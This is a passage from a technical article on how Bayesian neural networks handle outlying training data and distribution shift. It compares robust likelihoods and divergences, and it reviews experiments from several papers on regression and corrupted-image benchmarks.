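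One response is to raise the likelihood to a power below one, which widens the posterior. In the three-point example, a power of 0.1 gives a posterior mean of 1.56 and a standard deviation of 0.79, so a slope of 1 becomes plausible again. But this helps only because it gives the prior more weight, and with enough data the posterior would still concentrate on the same wrong slope. Many variational networks are trained with the reverse adjustment, which multiplies the KL term of the ELBO by a factor below one. In the same example, a factor of 0.1 gives a mean of 4.10 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so this adjustment makes the effect of an outlier worse.

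Making the network more flexible does not remove the effect of outliers. Suppose one reading in twenty is faulty at every input. Under Gaussian noise of fixed variance, the function closest in KL divergence is the average of the good and bad readings at each input, and a more flexible network can only approximate that average better. In a large dataset, errors that fall equally above and below the truth cancel, but a sensor that always reads too high biases every forecast. Jewson blames neither the data nor the model, since an outlier may equally reflect a part of the process that the model leaves out.

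### Protection from the prior and from averaging

One could reasonably expect a Bayesian network to resist a single outlier. A flexible network's fitted curve has to bend sharply to reach the point, the prior may make sharp bends improbable, and averaging predictions across networks reduces the influence of the few that bend. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) lists priors that penalise large parameter values among the classical Bayesian remedies for outliers, along with heavy-tailed models and mixtures that include a component for contaminated data.

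This protection can work when the outlier is moderate. Missing a target by $r$ noise standard deviations lowers the log-likelihood by $r^2/2$ nats. In the earlier calculation for the house-price data, a hidden unit had to improve the fit by about 23 nats to be worth keeping. A unit that corrects only one bad price reaches that threshold when $r$ is about 6.8, and for smaller $r$ the ELBO is higher if the outlier is left unfitted. The river gauge read 24 metres when the true level was 2.4. If the assumed noise has a standard deviation of half a metre, predicting the true level lowers the log-likelihood by about 930 nats, so a prior that penalises each unit by 23 nats does little to stop the network from fitting the bad reading.

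Averaging fails in the same circumstances, because the noise model gives almost no weight to networks that ignore the outlier. In the three-point example, the posterior density at a slope of 1 is less than a ten-billionth of the density at the peak. A stronger prior, with a variance of 1/19, could bring the posterior mean back to 1, but the two good readings alone would then give a slope of only 0.21. Preventing a sharp bend can also spread the error, which stays near the bad reading in a network that bends. The one-weight model cannot bend, so its predictions are wrong everywhere except at zero.

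The best evidence for some protection against outliers comes from classification. Label smoothing, a common way to reduce the effect of wrong labels, replaces a label of 1 with, say, 0.9 and divides the rest among the other classes. *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) shows that variational training has a similar effect but smooths the labels of atypical or ambiguous examples more. When the data contained labelling errors, IVON, a variational training method, consistently beat ordinary label smoothing, by up to 9% in accuracy.

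This effect arises during training, so it is a form of regularisation and does not depend on averaging predictions. It may be harmful when the dataset is small, because an atypical example may be a correctly labelled rare case, and possibly the only one of its kind in a set of forty.

### Corrupting one training target in twenty

*Gradient conjugate priors and multi-layer neural networks* compared Bayesian and ordinary networks on contaminated regression data. It replaced 5% of the targets in each training set with draws from a Gaussian centred on the average target, with a standard deviation ten times that of the targets, and left the test data clean.

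Two of the Bayesian methods, Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) and probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), used one noise variance for all inputs. SVGD represents the posterior by a set of networks that it adjusts together, and PBP passes means and variances through a single network. The third method averaged predictions over random dropout masks. Both it and the point estimate used a noise variance that depended on the input. The table gives the root mean squared error with clean training data, then with 5% outliers.

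| Dataset and number of examples | SVGD | PBP | Dropout averaging | Point estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht resistance, 308 | 0.88 → 13.37 | 1.04 → 17.55 | 0.78 → 2.62 | 0.82 → 2.52 |
| House prices, 506 | 2.93 → 11.39 | 2.99 → 8.64 | 3.55 → 4.17 | 3.63 → 3.66 |
| Concrete strength, 1,030 | 5.15 → 16.92 | 5.37 → 9.88 | 5.45 → 6.94 | 5.29 → 6.06 |
| Power plant output, 9,568 | 4.13 → 5.53 | 4.11 → 4.60 | 4.19 → 4.67 | 4.15 → 4.73 |

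SVGD and PBP were often the most accurate methods on clean data and the least accurate on contaminated data. The most likely reason is that both assume a constant noise variance. Outliers this large add about five times the targets' variance to the average squared error, so a constant noise variance has to exceed all the variation that the network is meant to model. A point estimate with a constant variance would have tested this explanation, but the experiment did not include one.

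Dropout averaging and the point estimate have the same noise model, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of averaging. Averaging made no consistent difference. On the contaminated data, the point estimate had the lower error on four of the six datasets, usually by less than the variation between data splits.

Outliers also damaged the variance estimates of networks whose average error barely changed. The experiment removed the test cases with the highest predicted variance one at a time and averaged the error of the remaining cases across all the removals. If the variance identifies the cases with large errors, this average should be well below the overall error. For the point estimate on house prices, the average was 2.00 with clean training data, against an overall error of 3.63. With outliers it was 3.40 against 3.66, so the predicted variance hardly distinguished good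 predictions from bad ones.

A simulation in the same paper shows that epistemic uncertainty does not reveal when outliers have distorted the fit. It used 400 points, about 5% of them outliers drawn uniformly from −4 to 16. At $x = 0$, the correct mean was 0 and the standard deviation 0.5, but the closest Gaussian to the contaminated data has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.9. All three Bayesian methods overestimated the noise, but their epistemic uncertainty was negligible because there were enough data to determine the wrong fit precisely.

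### Heavy-tailed noise with and without clipping

Sharma and Chatterjee (2021) ran an early experiment on a wider range of probabilistic models in *Winsorization for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks*. Winsorization clips extreme values. With a limit of 5%, it replaces the lowest 5% of values with the lowest remaining value and the highest 5% with the highest remaining value. Their five datasets covered crop yields, Californian house prices, carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, Portuguese forest fires and the drug sensitivity of cancer cells.

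Sharma and Chatterjee added standard Cauchy noise to the targets, the features or both. The Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that about 6% of draws lie beyond ±10. Every training example received noise, so the experiment tests the effect of heavy-tailed noise throughout the data more than the effect of a few isolated faults.

The table shows the mean squared error on clean test data when the noise was in the training targets. Concrete dropout is Monte Carlo dropout with a learned dropout rate. The mixture density network predicts a weighted combination of two Gaussians for each input.

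| Dataset | Concrete dropout: clean | Noisy | Noisy, clipped | Mixture network: clean | Noisy | Noisy, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop yields | 3.25 | 22.27 | 6.02 | 2.72 | 9.29 | 3.49 |
| House prices | 0.35 | 3.91 | 2.65 | 0.35 | 134.64 | 2.29 |
| Carbon dioxide | 3.16 | 27.89 | 9.71 | 0.77 | 263.51 | 13.34 |
| Forest fires | 14.10 | 55.19 | 16.95 | 26.24 | 94.78 | 31.60 |
| Drug sensitivity | 7.49 | 16.38 | 11.89 | 7.99 | 24.82 | 9.85 |

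Averaging over dropout did not protect the predictions from outliers, since the error on crop yields rose almost sevenfold. Clipping helped both models on all five datasets but never restored the accuracy achieved on clean data. The clipping was severe, replacing about half of the targets with a limit of 25% at each end. Sharma and Chatterjee also chose the limit that gave the lowest average test error, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

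The paper concludes that Gaussian processes are extremely vulnerable to outliers and that deep learning is generally more robust. Its results support this much less when the noise is in the targets than when it is in the features. With noisy targets, the exact Gaussian process had an error of 12.94 on crop yields, lower than the 22.27 for concrete dropout. With noisy features, its error was 72.27, about the same as predicting a yield of zero for every county. At least one neural network did just as badly in that test, since a mixture network with four Gaussians also had an error of 72.27.

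The results on contaminated test data are harder to accept. With noise in the crop-yield targets of both the training and test sets, the Gaussian process had an error of 2.21, the same as with no noise. No model can predict independent Cauchy noise in a test target, so the error should have been far higher.

The fully variational network was never tested on contaminated data. Sharma and Chatterjee trained it with flipout in all 14 layers, and on clean crop data its mean squared error was 10,349, compared with 1.92 for an ordinary network. Using flipout in only five layers gave errors between 2.53 and 2.72. On the forest fire data, the fully variational network's error was 2,016, compared with 12.93 for concrete dropout. Its median absolute error was only slightly higher, so a few enormous errors must explain the difference. Because the network failed to fit the data, these results can't show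 how a well-trained variational network would respond to outliers.

The contaminated tests also left out the ordinary network. Mixture density networks have a single value for each weight, but they use a different noise model. The experiment therefore cannot show whether weight uncertainty helps or hurts when the training data contain outliers.

### Heavy-tailed distributions over the weights

In *From Overfitting to Reliability*, Amirkhanian and Huber (2025) propose a hierarchical approximate Bayesian neural network (HABNN) whose weights have Student-t distributions instead of Gaussian ones. They argue that Gaussian weight priors leave networks vulnerable to outliers. But their noise model is still Gaussian, so outlying target values are no more likely under it than before.

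A heavy-tailed prior can even increase the effect of an outlier. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (Gagnon, 2021) studies how such priors resolve conflicts between the prior and the data by reducing the prior's influence, on the explicit assumption that the data are trustworthy. In the three-point example, the posterior peaks at 3.57 with a Gaussian prior, at 3.86 with a Student-t prior with 12 degrees of freedom, and at 4.03 with three degrees of freedom, closer to the maximum-likelihood estimate of 4.17.

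HABNN processes one example at a time and updates its weights by formula, without gradients. Its formula for the means is identical to that of two earlier methods with Gaussian weights, TAGI and KBNN, so a bad target moves the means in proportion to its distance from the prediction. The formula for the variances is different, since it multiplies part of the variance by

$$\frac{\nu + d^2}{\nu - 1},$$

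in the case of a single output, where $\nu$ is the degrees of freedom and $d$ is the distance between target and prediction in units of the predicted spread. A surprising target therefore makes the weights more uncertain, which does not happen in the Gaussian model with known noise.

In the one-weight example, with the 12 initial degrees of freedom used in Amirkhanian and Huber's experiments, the update still gives a slope of 3.57 after the bad reading. But the standard deviation becomes about 1.9 instead of 0.38, so a slope of 1 remains plausible. This benefit shrinks as examples accumulate, because each one adds a degree of freedom. An equally surprising target multiplies the variance by 25 if it is the third example, by 2.5 after 200 examples and by 1.3 after 1,000.

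Amirkhanian and Huber used six regression datasets and changed the test inputs, multiplying them by 0.1 or 2 or adding three standard deviations, so their experiments do not test the effect of outlying training targets. They compared HABNN with seven approximate Bayesian methods, including PBP, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and a Laplace approximation, but not with an ordinary network or a deep ensemble. By their figures for the change in root mean squared error, HABNN ranked among the top three on three of the six datasets and fifth of eight on two others, although they write that it was in the top three on all six. This ranking is based on how much each method's error changed when the inputs changed, so it can favour a method that is inaccurate on both the original and the changed inputs.

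HABNN's accuracy on ordinary test data was poor. Its root mean squared error on unscaled data was 16.8 for concrete strength and 15.3 for yacht resistance. The ordinary network in *Gradient conjugate priors and multi-layer neural networks*, which also had 50 hidden units, had errors of 5.3 and 0.8. These rose to only 6.1 and 2.5 when 5% of its training targets were corrupted. Some of HABNN's baselines also performed far worse than usual. PBP had an error of 693 on concrete strength after one pass through the unscaled data, compared with 5.4 in the other paper.

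## Noise models and losses that limit the influence of outliers

Under Gaussian noise, a training target pulls on the fit in proportion to its distance from the prediction. Other noise models weaken the pull of distant targets. Let $r = y - f(x;w)$ be the residual, and define the influence of an example as the derivative of its log-likelihood with respect to the prediction. With a noise scale of 1, the influence is

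$$r \;\;\text{(Gaussian)}, \qquad \frac{(\nu+1)\,r}{\nu + r^2} \;\;\text{(Student's } t\text{)},$$

where $\nu$ is the degrees of freedom, which sets how heavy the tails are. With $\nu = 5$ and a residual of 19, about the size of the sensor fault in the three-point example, the Gaussian influence is 19 and the Student's t influence is 0.31.

For small residuals, the Student's t influence rises almost as it does under a Gaussian, because both distributions have a rounded peak. It reaches its maximum of 1.34 at $r = \sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. Further out, the influence falls because the log density declines only as fast as $(\nu+1)\log r$, whose slope shrinks as $r$ grows.

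Student's t noise is equivalent to Gaussian noise with a different, unknown variance for each example. A large residual is evidence that the example's variance was large, which makes the example less informative. Its expected precision is $(\nu+1)/(\nu+r^2)$, or 0.016 for a residual of 19, so the example counts about a sixtieth as much as one with a known variance of 1.

### Which outliers can move a variational network

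*Variational Inference based on Robust Divergences* (Futami, Sato and Sugiyama, 2017) extended influence analysis to variational networks. Its influence function measures how quickly the fitted parameters change when a small fraction of the training data moves to a chosen point. If the function can grow without limit as that point moves away from the rest of the data, a single outlier can distort the fit by any amount.

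With Gaussian noise, an example's effect on the mean of a weight depends on the average, over the approximate posterior, of

$$(y - f(x;w))\,\frac{\partial f(x;w)}{\partial w}.$$

A corrupt target increases the residual. A corrupt input can increase the derivative as well, because in a ReLU network the derivative with respect to a first-layer weight is proportional to the input. A tanh unit flattens out for large inputs, which limits the derivative.

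| Activation | Regression, corrupt target | Regression, corrupt input | Classification, corrupt input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| ReLU | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| tanh | No limit | Limited | Limited |

A wrong class label always has limited influence on the weights. Futami and colleagues also state that the influence on biases is always limited, but that cannot be right for a corrupt regression target, because the derivative with respect to the output bias is the residual, which can be arbitrarily large.

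Averaging over the weights does not limit the influence of outliers when the noise model does not already do so. Futami and colleagues note that outliers influence ordinary variational inference much as they influence maximum likelihood.

### The beta and gamma divergences

Their remedy keeps the Gaussian noise model but replaces the negative log-likelihood in the ELBO. The beta divergence gives each example the loss

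$$\ell_\beta = -\frac{\beta+1}{\beta}\,p(y \mid x,w)^{\beta} + \int p(y' \mid x,w)^{1+\beta}\,dy'.$$

The gradient of the first term is, up to a constant factor, the usual log-likelihood gradient multiplied by $p(y \mid x,w)^\beta$. An example that has very low probability under the model therefore has almost no effect. The integral penalises narrow densities and keeps the estimate unbiased when the model is right. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary variational inference.

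For unit Gaussian noise the integral is constant, and the influence is proportional to $r\,e^{-\beta r^2/2}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the constant of proportionality is almost exactly 1.

| Residual | Gaussian | Student's t, $\nu = 5$ | Beta loss, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 19 | 19 | 0.31 | 0.0000003 |

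The gamma divergence uses the loss

$$\ell_\gamma = -\frac{\gamma+1}{\gamma}\,\frac{p(y \mid x,w)^{\gamma}}{\left(\int p(y' \mid x,w)^{1+\gamma}\,dy'\right)^{\gamma/(1+\gamma)}}.$$

With fixed Gaussian noise, the gamma loss has the same kind of influence as the beta loss. The two differ in classification and when the model also learns the noise variance. Theory also favors the gamma loss when a large share of the data is bad, a case that influence functions don't cover because they describe only the effect of a very small share.

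Both losses limit the influence of corrupt targets and inputs for all three activations in the table above. With tanh, though, an extreme input can still have some influence on predictions. It saturates hidden units at 1 or −1, values that good examples also produce, so the values passed to later layers don't show that the input was extreme.

Futami and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units and added large errors to the inputs and targets of some training examples. They chose $\beta$, $\gamma$ and the degrees of freedom by cross-validation. The table gives the root mean squared error with 0%, 10% and 20% outliers.

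| Dataset and number of examples | Gaussian | Student's t | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength, 1,030 | 8.87 → 15.7 → 16.8 | 7.34 → 8.94 → 11.1 | 7.58 → 8.11 → 8.15 | 7.34 → 8.26 → 9.25 |
| Power plant output, 9,568 | 4.41 → 6.44 → 9.97 | 4.43 → 4.54 → 4.56 | 4.37 → 4.39 → 4.41 | 4.45 → 4.47 → 4.53 |
| Protein structure, 45,730 | 5.61 → 6.13 → 6.14 | 4.79 → 4.92 → 4.98 | 4.86 → 4.91 → 4.96 | 4.79 → 4.90 → 4.95 |

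Student's t noise with the ordinary ELBO gave most of the protection against outliers on the two larger datasets. On the concrete data with 20% outliers, it was less accurate on average than the divergences, but its results varied widely between runs.

On spam classification with 20% outliers, the accuracy of ordinary variational inference fell from 90.9% to 60.6%, while that of the beta loss fell only from 93.3% to 92.2%. On a dataset of brain recordings, the beta loss reached only 56.0%, no better than ordinary variational inference, while the gamma loss reached 72.2%. On a forest cover dataset, a noise model that gives every label some chance of being flipped reached 71.4%, nearly as high as the gamma loss's 72.3%.

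### Limited influence and too few good readings

A noise model or loss that limits the influence of outliers can still give a poor fit. In the earlier example of a bad input, the observation $y = 1.2$ at $x = 10$ lowered the MAP slope under Gaussian noise to 0.16. The slope is 0.15 with Student's t noise and 0.16 with the beta loss at $\beta = 0.1$, so neither alternative helps.

Both methods discount a reading only if its residual is large, and here the line passes close to the bad reading. The line misses the good readings by less than two noise standard deviations, which is not enough to outweigh the bad one. Robust methods need enough good data to identify the outlier. If each good reading occurs twenty times, the Student's t slope rises to 0.93, while the Gaussian slope reaches only 0.56.

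### Posteriors that use other losses

With a beta or gamma loss in place of the log-likelihood, the result is no longer a posterior in the sense of Bayes' rule. It belongs to a wider class called generalised posteriors, which have the form

$$\pi(w \mid D) \propto p(w)\,\exp\left(-\omega \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w; x_i, y_i)\right).$$

The ordinary posterior uses the negative log-likelihood as $\ell$ and sets $\omega = 1$. For other losses, the scale $\omega$ has no obvious value, although it determines how far the data can move the result from the prior. For example, converting the river levels from metres to centimetres makes every probability density 100 times smaller, so a beta loss with $\beta = 0.5$ becomes ten times smaller. Unless $\omega$ changes too, the readings then have a tenth of their previous weight relative to the prior.

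Sonobe, Momozaki and Nakagawa (2025), in *Sampling from density power divergence-based generalized posterior distribution via stochastic optimization*, avoid choosing $\omega$ when sampling from a posterior based on the density power divergence, also called the beta divergence. For each draw, they give the training examples random weights and minimise the weighted loss by stochastic gradient descent. Each draw is therefore a point estimate trained with a robust loss, much like one member of an ensemble. Prior knowledge is difficult to include, a drawback that matters most when data are few. The method covers general parametric models and generalised linear models.

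*Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara, 2026) also estimates the fraction of outliers in the data. If outliers fall where the model's density is almost zero, the average of $p^\gamma$ over the data is lower than the model predicts, and the relative shortfall estimates that fraction. The method, Hölder–Bayes, sets $\omega$ from the spread of the data, which has the same effect as standardising the data first. Outliers inflate that spread, so a robust measure of it may be preferable.

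Fujisawa and colleagues tested linear regression with 1,000 training examples. They shifted up to 40% of the targets upwards by six noise standard deviations. At 40%, Hölder–Bayes estimated the fraction of outliers as 0.399 on average, and its test error stayed near the noise level of 1. The test error was 2.60 with a Gaussian likelihood and 2.32 with a Student's t likelihood, which reduces each outlier's influence but does not remove it. Here, hundreds of outliers pulled the fit in the same direction.

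Rho-posteriors take a different approach. They compare two settings of the parameters through the ratio $u$ of the probabilities that they assign to an observation. The log-likelihood would score this comparison as $\log u$, which can be arbitrarily large. The rho-posterior replaces it with

$$\psi(u) = \frac{\sqrt{u}-1}{\sqrt{u}+1},$$

which always lies between −1 and 1. One observation therefore has a limited effect on any comparison, however improbable it is under one of the settings.

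The original rho-posterior of Baraud and Birgé compares every setting with its strongest rival, which takes too much computation to be practical. In *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors*, Khribch and Alquier (2026) replace the strongest rival with a weighted average over rivals. Their variational version trains two distributions against each other, one over candidate settings and one over rivals.

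A bound on the squared Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1, shows that the result stays close to the best distribution in the model even when some data are bad. The bound's constants are so large that with 200 examples it exceeds 1 even for a typical one-parameter model, so it guarantees nothing at that sample size.

The regression theorem allows priors on deep networks, but the experiments use simple distributions and regression models. Fujisawa and colleagues also tested only simple distributions and linear regression. Of the groups whose work on alternative losses is described here, only Futami and colleagues ran experiments with neural networks.

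### Student's t noise in variational networks

Hsia, Heyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Likelihood Distributions*, compared Gaussian, skew-normal (a Gaussian variant with one longer tail) and Student's t likelihoods, the last with five degrees of freedom, in mean-field networks. Every comparison used 30 random seeds.

The first experiment used a cubic curve with Gaussian, skewed or heavy-tailed noise and four network shapes. With 3,000 or 30,000 examples, the Student's t likelihood was significantly better in 32 of 48 comparisons of squared error and CRPS, and no likelihood was clearly best in the other 16. A larger experiment had 20 inputs, five outputs and five types of noise. Student's t was best in 108 of 160 comparisons and Gaussian in 23, and none was clearly best in the other 29.

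The networks also predicted power plant output and German electricity demand. Student's t had the best continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for 17 of the 18 combinations of dataset and network shape. It had the best squared error for 11 combinations, and Gaussian had the best for three.

The results were less favourable to the Student's t likelihood when there was little data. With 300 examples and Gaussian noise, the Gaussian likelihood was significantly better in five of eight comparisons, and Student's t in none. Across all noise types with 300 examples, the Gaussian likelihood had a lower average CRPS in 11 of the 12 combinations of noise and network shape, and tied in the other. This was true even when the noise followed a Student's t distribution, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

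Some of the improvements from the Student's t likelihood on larger datasets have little to do with outliers. With 3,000 examples and Gaussian noise, networks with four layers of eight units had an average squared error of 133 under the Gaussian likelihood and 11 under Student's t. The data had no outliers, so Student's t must have made these networks easier to train. With 30,000 examples and skewed noise, networks with eight layers of four units had an error of 142.2 under the Gaussian likelihood and 141.7 under Student's t. This difference was highly significant, but the other network shapes had errors of about 0.7, so the narrow networks had not learned the curve under either likelihood.

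The way Hsia and colleagues set the scale of the likelihood may explain the effect on training. They used the spread of the network's outputs over several draws of the weights, rather than giving the noise its own scale. If that spread is small early in training, a typical error is many times larger than the scale, and the Gaussian gradient becomes very large, whereas a Student's t likelihood would limit the gradient.

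This choice also mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. To describe noise with a standard deviation of 3, the sampled networks' predictions must still differ by about 3, even after 30,000 examples have determined the curve precisely. The experiments therefore do not show how Student's t noise would perform in a network with a separate noise scale.

The same choice affects the test of how heavy the tails should be. The scale formula contains the factor $\sqrt{(\nu-2)/\nu}$, which is zero at $\nu = 2$ and leaves a scale of only 0.00001. Hsia and colleagues found very poor results at $\nu = 2$ and chose $\nu = 5$ partly for that reason, but the tiny scale could have caused those results rather than the heavier tails.

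### Why the Gaussian likelihood won on lognormal noise

With lognormal noise, which has a long right tail, the Gaussian likelihood had significantly lower squared error in 10 of 16 comparisons, and Student's t in none. Student's t had the better CRPS in 13 of 16. Hsia and colleagues explain that the Gaussian likelihood effectively ignores extreme residuals, while Student's t shifts its centre to accommodate them.

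The influence formulas imply the opposite, because for a given scale, a residual of 10 pulls the Gaussian fit with a force of 10, but the Student's t fit with only 0.57. A better explanation is that predicting the mean minimizes squared error, and the long tail raises the mean above most of the data. The tail therefore pulls the Gaussian fit up to the mean, while the Student's t fit gives the tail less weight and stays closer to the bulk of the data.

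If the logarithm of a lognormal variable has a standard deviation of 1, the variable's median is 0.3 of its own standard deviations below its mean. A fit near the median has a larger squared error than one near the mean, but it can have a lower (better) CRPS because its distribution matches the bulk of the data more closely. In one comparison with 10,000 examples, a Student's t likelihood had a 2% higher squared error and a 6% lower CRPS than a Gaussian likelihood.

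When a long tail reflects real events, such as a river occasionally rising far more than the rainfall suggests, a forecast centred on the typical day will be too low on average.

### Robust noise with point estimates

A robust loss does not require a distribution over weights. Ordinary training can minimise the negative log-likelihood of Student's t noise, or the beta loss, as easily as squared error. The three-point example with the faulty reading of 20 shows the effect of each choice. Without the fault, the slope fitted under Gaussian noise was 0.83.

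| Weights | Noise model | Slope | Standard deviation of the forecast at $x^* = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | Gaussian | 3.57 | 1.0 |
| Bayesian | Gaussian | 3.57 | 3.9 |
| MAP | Student's t, $\nu = 5$ | 0.90 | 1.3 |
| Bayesian | Student's t, $\nu = 5$ | 0.88 | 4.5 |

Switching to Student's t noise corrects the slope whether or not the weights have a distribution. Averaging over the weights hardly changes the slope but widens the forecast far from the data. Protection from the fault therefore requires Student's t noise, and a forecast with realistic uncertainty at $x^* = 10$ also requires averaging over the weights.

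Experiments by Khribch and Alquier support this on simple models. They fitted 13 coefficients to 200 points on a smooth curve and replaced up to 10% of the noise with extreme values. The estimation error of both maximum likelihood and ordinary Bayesian inference rose from near zero to over 2, while that of the rho-posterior rose only from 0.07 to 0.14.

They also corrupted 10% of the training targets in two real datasets, on house prices and the age of abalone, and compared the rho-posterior with Huber regression. Huber regression gives a point estimate using a loss that is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones, so an observation's influence stops growing once its residual passes a threshold. The two methods had similarly concentrated test errors.

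Futami et al. and Hsia et al. trained only Bayesian networks, so their gains over networks with Gaussian noise could come entirely from the change of loss. A MAP network with the same loss might predict just as accurately. A decisive experiment would train both MAP and Bayesian networks with Gaussian and with Student's t noise, using the same prior and the same corrupted data.

### When the outlier is a real event

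A robust loss gives less weight to an example that lies far from the model's prediction, whatever the reason. Suppose an ice jam raised the river by 19 noise standard deviations on one of the 200 days. If the rest of the record contains nothing similar, the loss reduces the flood's weight just as it would for a sensor fault.

A network can easily fail to fit such an event. Under Gaussian noise, missing the flood lowers the log-likelihood by about 180 nats, far more than the penalty of about 23 nats for a hidden unit in the house-price example, so adding a unit to represent the flood raises the ELBO. Under Student's t noise with $\nu = 5$, missing the flood lowers the log-likelihood by only 12.9 nats, so the ELBO is higher if the network ignores it. Missing two similar floods would lower the log-likelihood by 25.8 nats, just enough to justify the unit.

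The tails of the noise model do not make up for this. A Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom and a scale of 1 gives a rise of at least 19 a probability of about one in 270,000, which is too low for planning in a town that saw such a flood once in 200 days.

Robustness also has a cost when all the data are good. Under Gaussian noise and with plenty of data, the beta loss estimates a mean with a variance that is larger than the least-squares variance by a factor of

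$$\left(\frac{(1+\beta)^2}{1+2\beta}\right)^{3/2}.$$

The increase is about 1% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 46% at $\beta = 0.9$, the two ends of the range that Futami and colleagues searched. With forty examples, cross-validation may not be a reliable way to choose $\beta$ within that range, because a single outlier in the held-out data can determine which value looks best.

A method can list surprising readings for someone to check, rather than discount them without reporting them. Hölder–Bayes ranks observations by how often its posterior draws select them as outliers. On regression data with no outliers, it still estimated that 3.5% of observations were outliers, on average. At that rate it would select seven of the 200 days, few enough to compare with photographs or a neighbouring gauge.

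Automatically removing suspected outliers is riskier. Fujisawa and colleagues corrupted 20% of the training targets in a dataset of Californian house prices, removed the records their method selected, and refitted a linear model. The method removed essentially all the corrupted records but also about 660 genuine ones. The average test error was 1.00, compared with 0.72 when they used the true labels to remove the corrupted records and the same number of genuine ones. Both approaches removed nearly all the corrupted records, so the difference must come mainly from which genuine records they removed. Much of it arose in one of the five data splits, where the refitted model made a very large error on a house with extreme characteristics.

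## Predictions on data that differ from the training data

A robust noise model limits how far bad training examples can distort the weights, but it does not help with unfamiliar inputs after training. A user may want the network to flag such an input as unfamiliar, predict accurately on it, or do both.

A network that is good at recognising unfamiliar inputs may still predict poorly on them. If the river gauge transmits −999, no useful forecast is possible, and the network should give a very wide interval. If the town replaces the gauge with a slightly noisier one, the forecast should stay accurate, and a very wide interval for every reading would be useless. Much of the research on prediction under distribution shift concerns covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relationship between input and target stays the same.

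*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) established the usual design for such tests. It compared many methods on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at increasing intensity. Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates both fell as the corruption increased. Deep ensembles were among the most robust methods, while temperature scaling fitted on uncorrupted data helped little. The Bayesian methods tested were all approximations that required little computation, so the results don't show how the exact posterior would behave.

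### Near-exact posteriors on corrupted photographs

Izmailov and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and first used their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples to test whether the network's confidence distinguished CIFAR-10 photographs from images in two other collections. The table gives the AUROC. ODIN and the Mahalanobis method are specialised detectors that do not require a distribution over weights.

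| Unfamiliar images | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

The Bayesian network was slightly better than the ensemble on both collections. On CIFAR-100, which resembles the training data, it matched ODIN. Both specialised detectors did much better than the Bayesian network on house numbers, which look very different from the training photographs.

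They then measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with the same corruptions at five intensities.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate (SGD) | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% |

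Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had the highest accuracy on ordinary images and the lowest on corrupted ones. It led a single network by six percentage points on ordinary images, but the single network was more accurate under severe corruption. On the most strongly pixelated images, the single network was 69% accurate, compared with 44% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

Izmailov and colleagues suggest that approximate Bayesian methods that do well on corrupted data may be approximating the posterior poorly. They reproduced the effect with a small fully connected network on MNIST. With strong Gaussian noise on the test images, the SGD network was nearly 60% accurate, while a single network drawn from the posterior was only about 20% accurate. Averaging makes up for the weakness of individual draws on clean images, but it could not do so under noise. A very cold posterior, at a temperature of 0.001, closed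 the accuracy gap with SGD.

### Weights that the data never test

The explanation comes from a companion paper by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. It starts with pixels near the edge of MNIST images, many of which are black (zero) in every training image.

A hidden unit in the first layer receives $\sum_i x_i w_i + b$. If pixel $i$ is zero in every training image, the likelihood doesn't depend on its weight $w_i$. If the prior also treats $w_i$ as independent of the other weights, the posterior of $w_i$ is the same as its prior, however many images the training set contains.

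This does no harm while the pixel stays black. Suppose, however, that 100 such pixels have a value of 0.5 in a test image and that each weight has a prior variance of 1. Together they add

$$100 \times 0.5^2 \times 1 = 25$$

to the variance of the unit's input, a standard deviation of 5. MAP training has no such problem. The L2 penalty is the only term in its objective that involves these weights, and it drives them to zero, so the network ignores the pixels.

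In a model that is linear in its weights, the random contributions from unfamiliar pixels cancel when many models are averaged, and only the interval widens, as Izmailov and colleagues show for Bayesian linear regression. A ReLU prevents this cancellation. If the unit's input should be 1 and the unfamiliar pixels add noise with a standard deviation of 5, the unit's output averages 2.5 across networks, with a standard deviation of 3.3. Later layers then receive values unlike any they received in training.

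The variance of 25 depends on the prior. The MNIST networks in the paper had a prior variance of 1/100, which would reduce the added variance to 0.25. But the tests also included Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. Even under the narrower prior, that much noise on 100 constant pixels would add a variance of about 9 on average.

Small starting weights, like an L2 penalty, help protect a point estimate. Without a penalty, gradient descent leaves weights that the training data do not constrain at their starting values, which are usually small. Izmailov and colleagues found that unpenalised networks were still fairly robust, but that larger starting values made them less accurate on most corruptions.

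### Linear dependence among inputs

The same problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant in the training data. Constant pixels are easy to delete before training, but a constant weighted sum can be much harder to notice.

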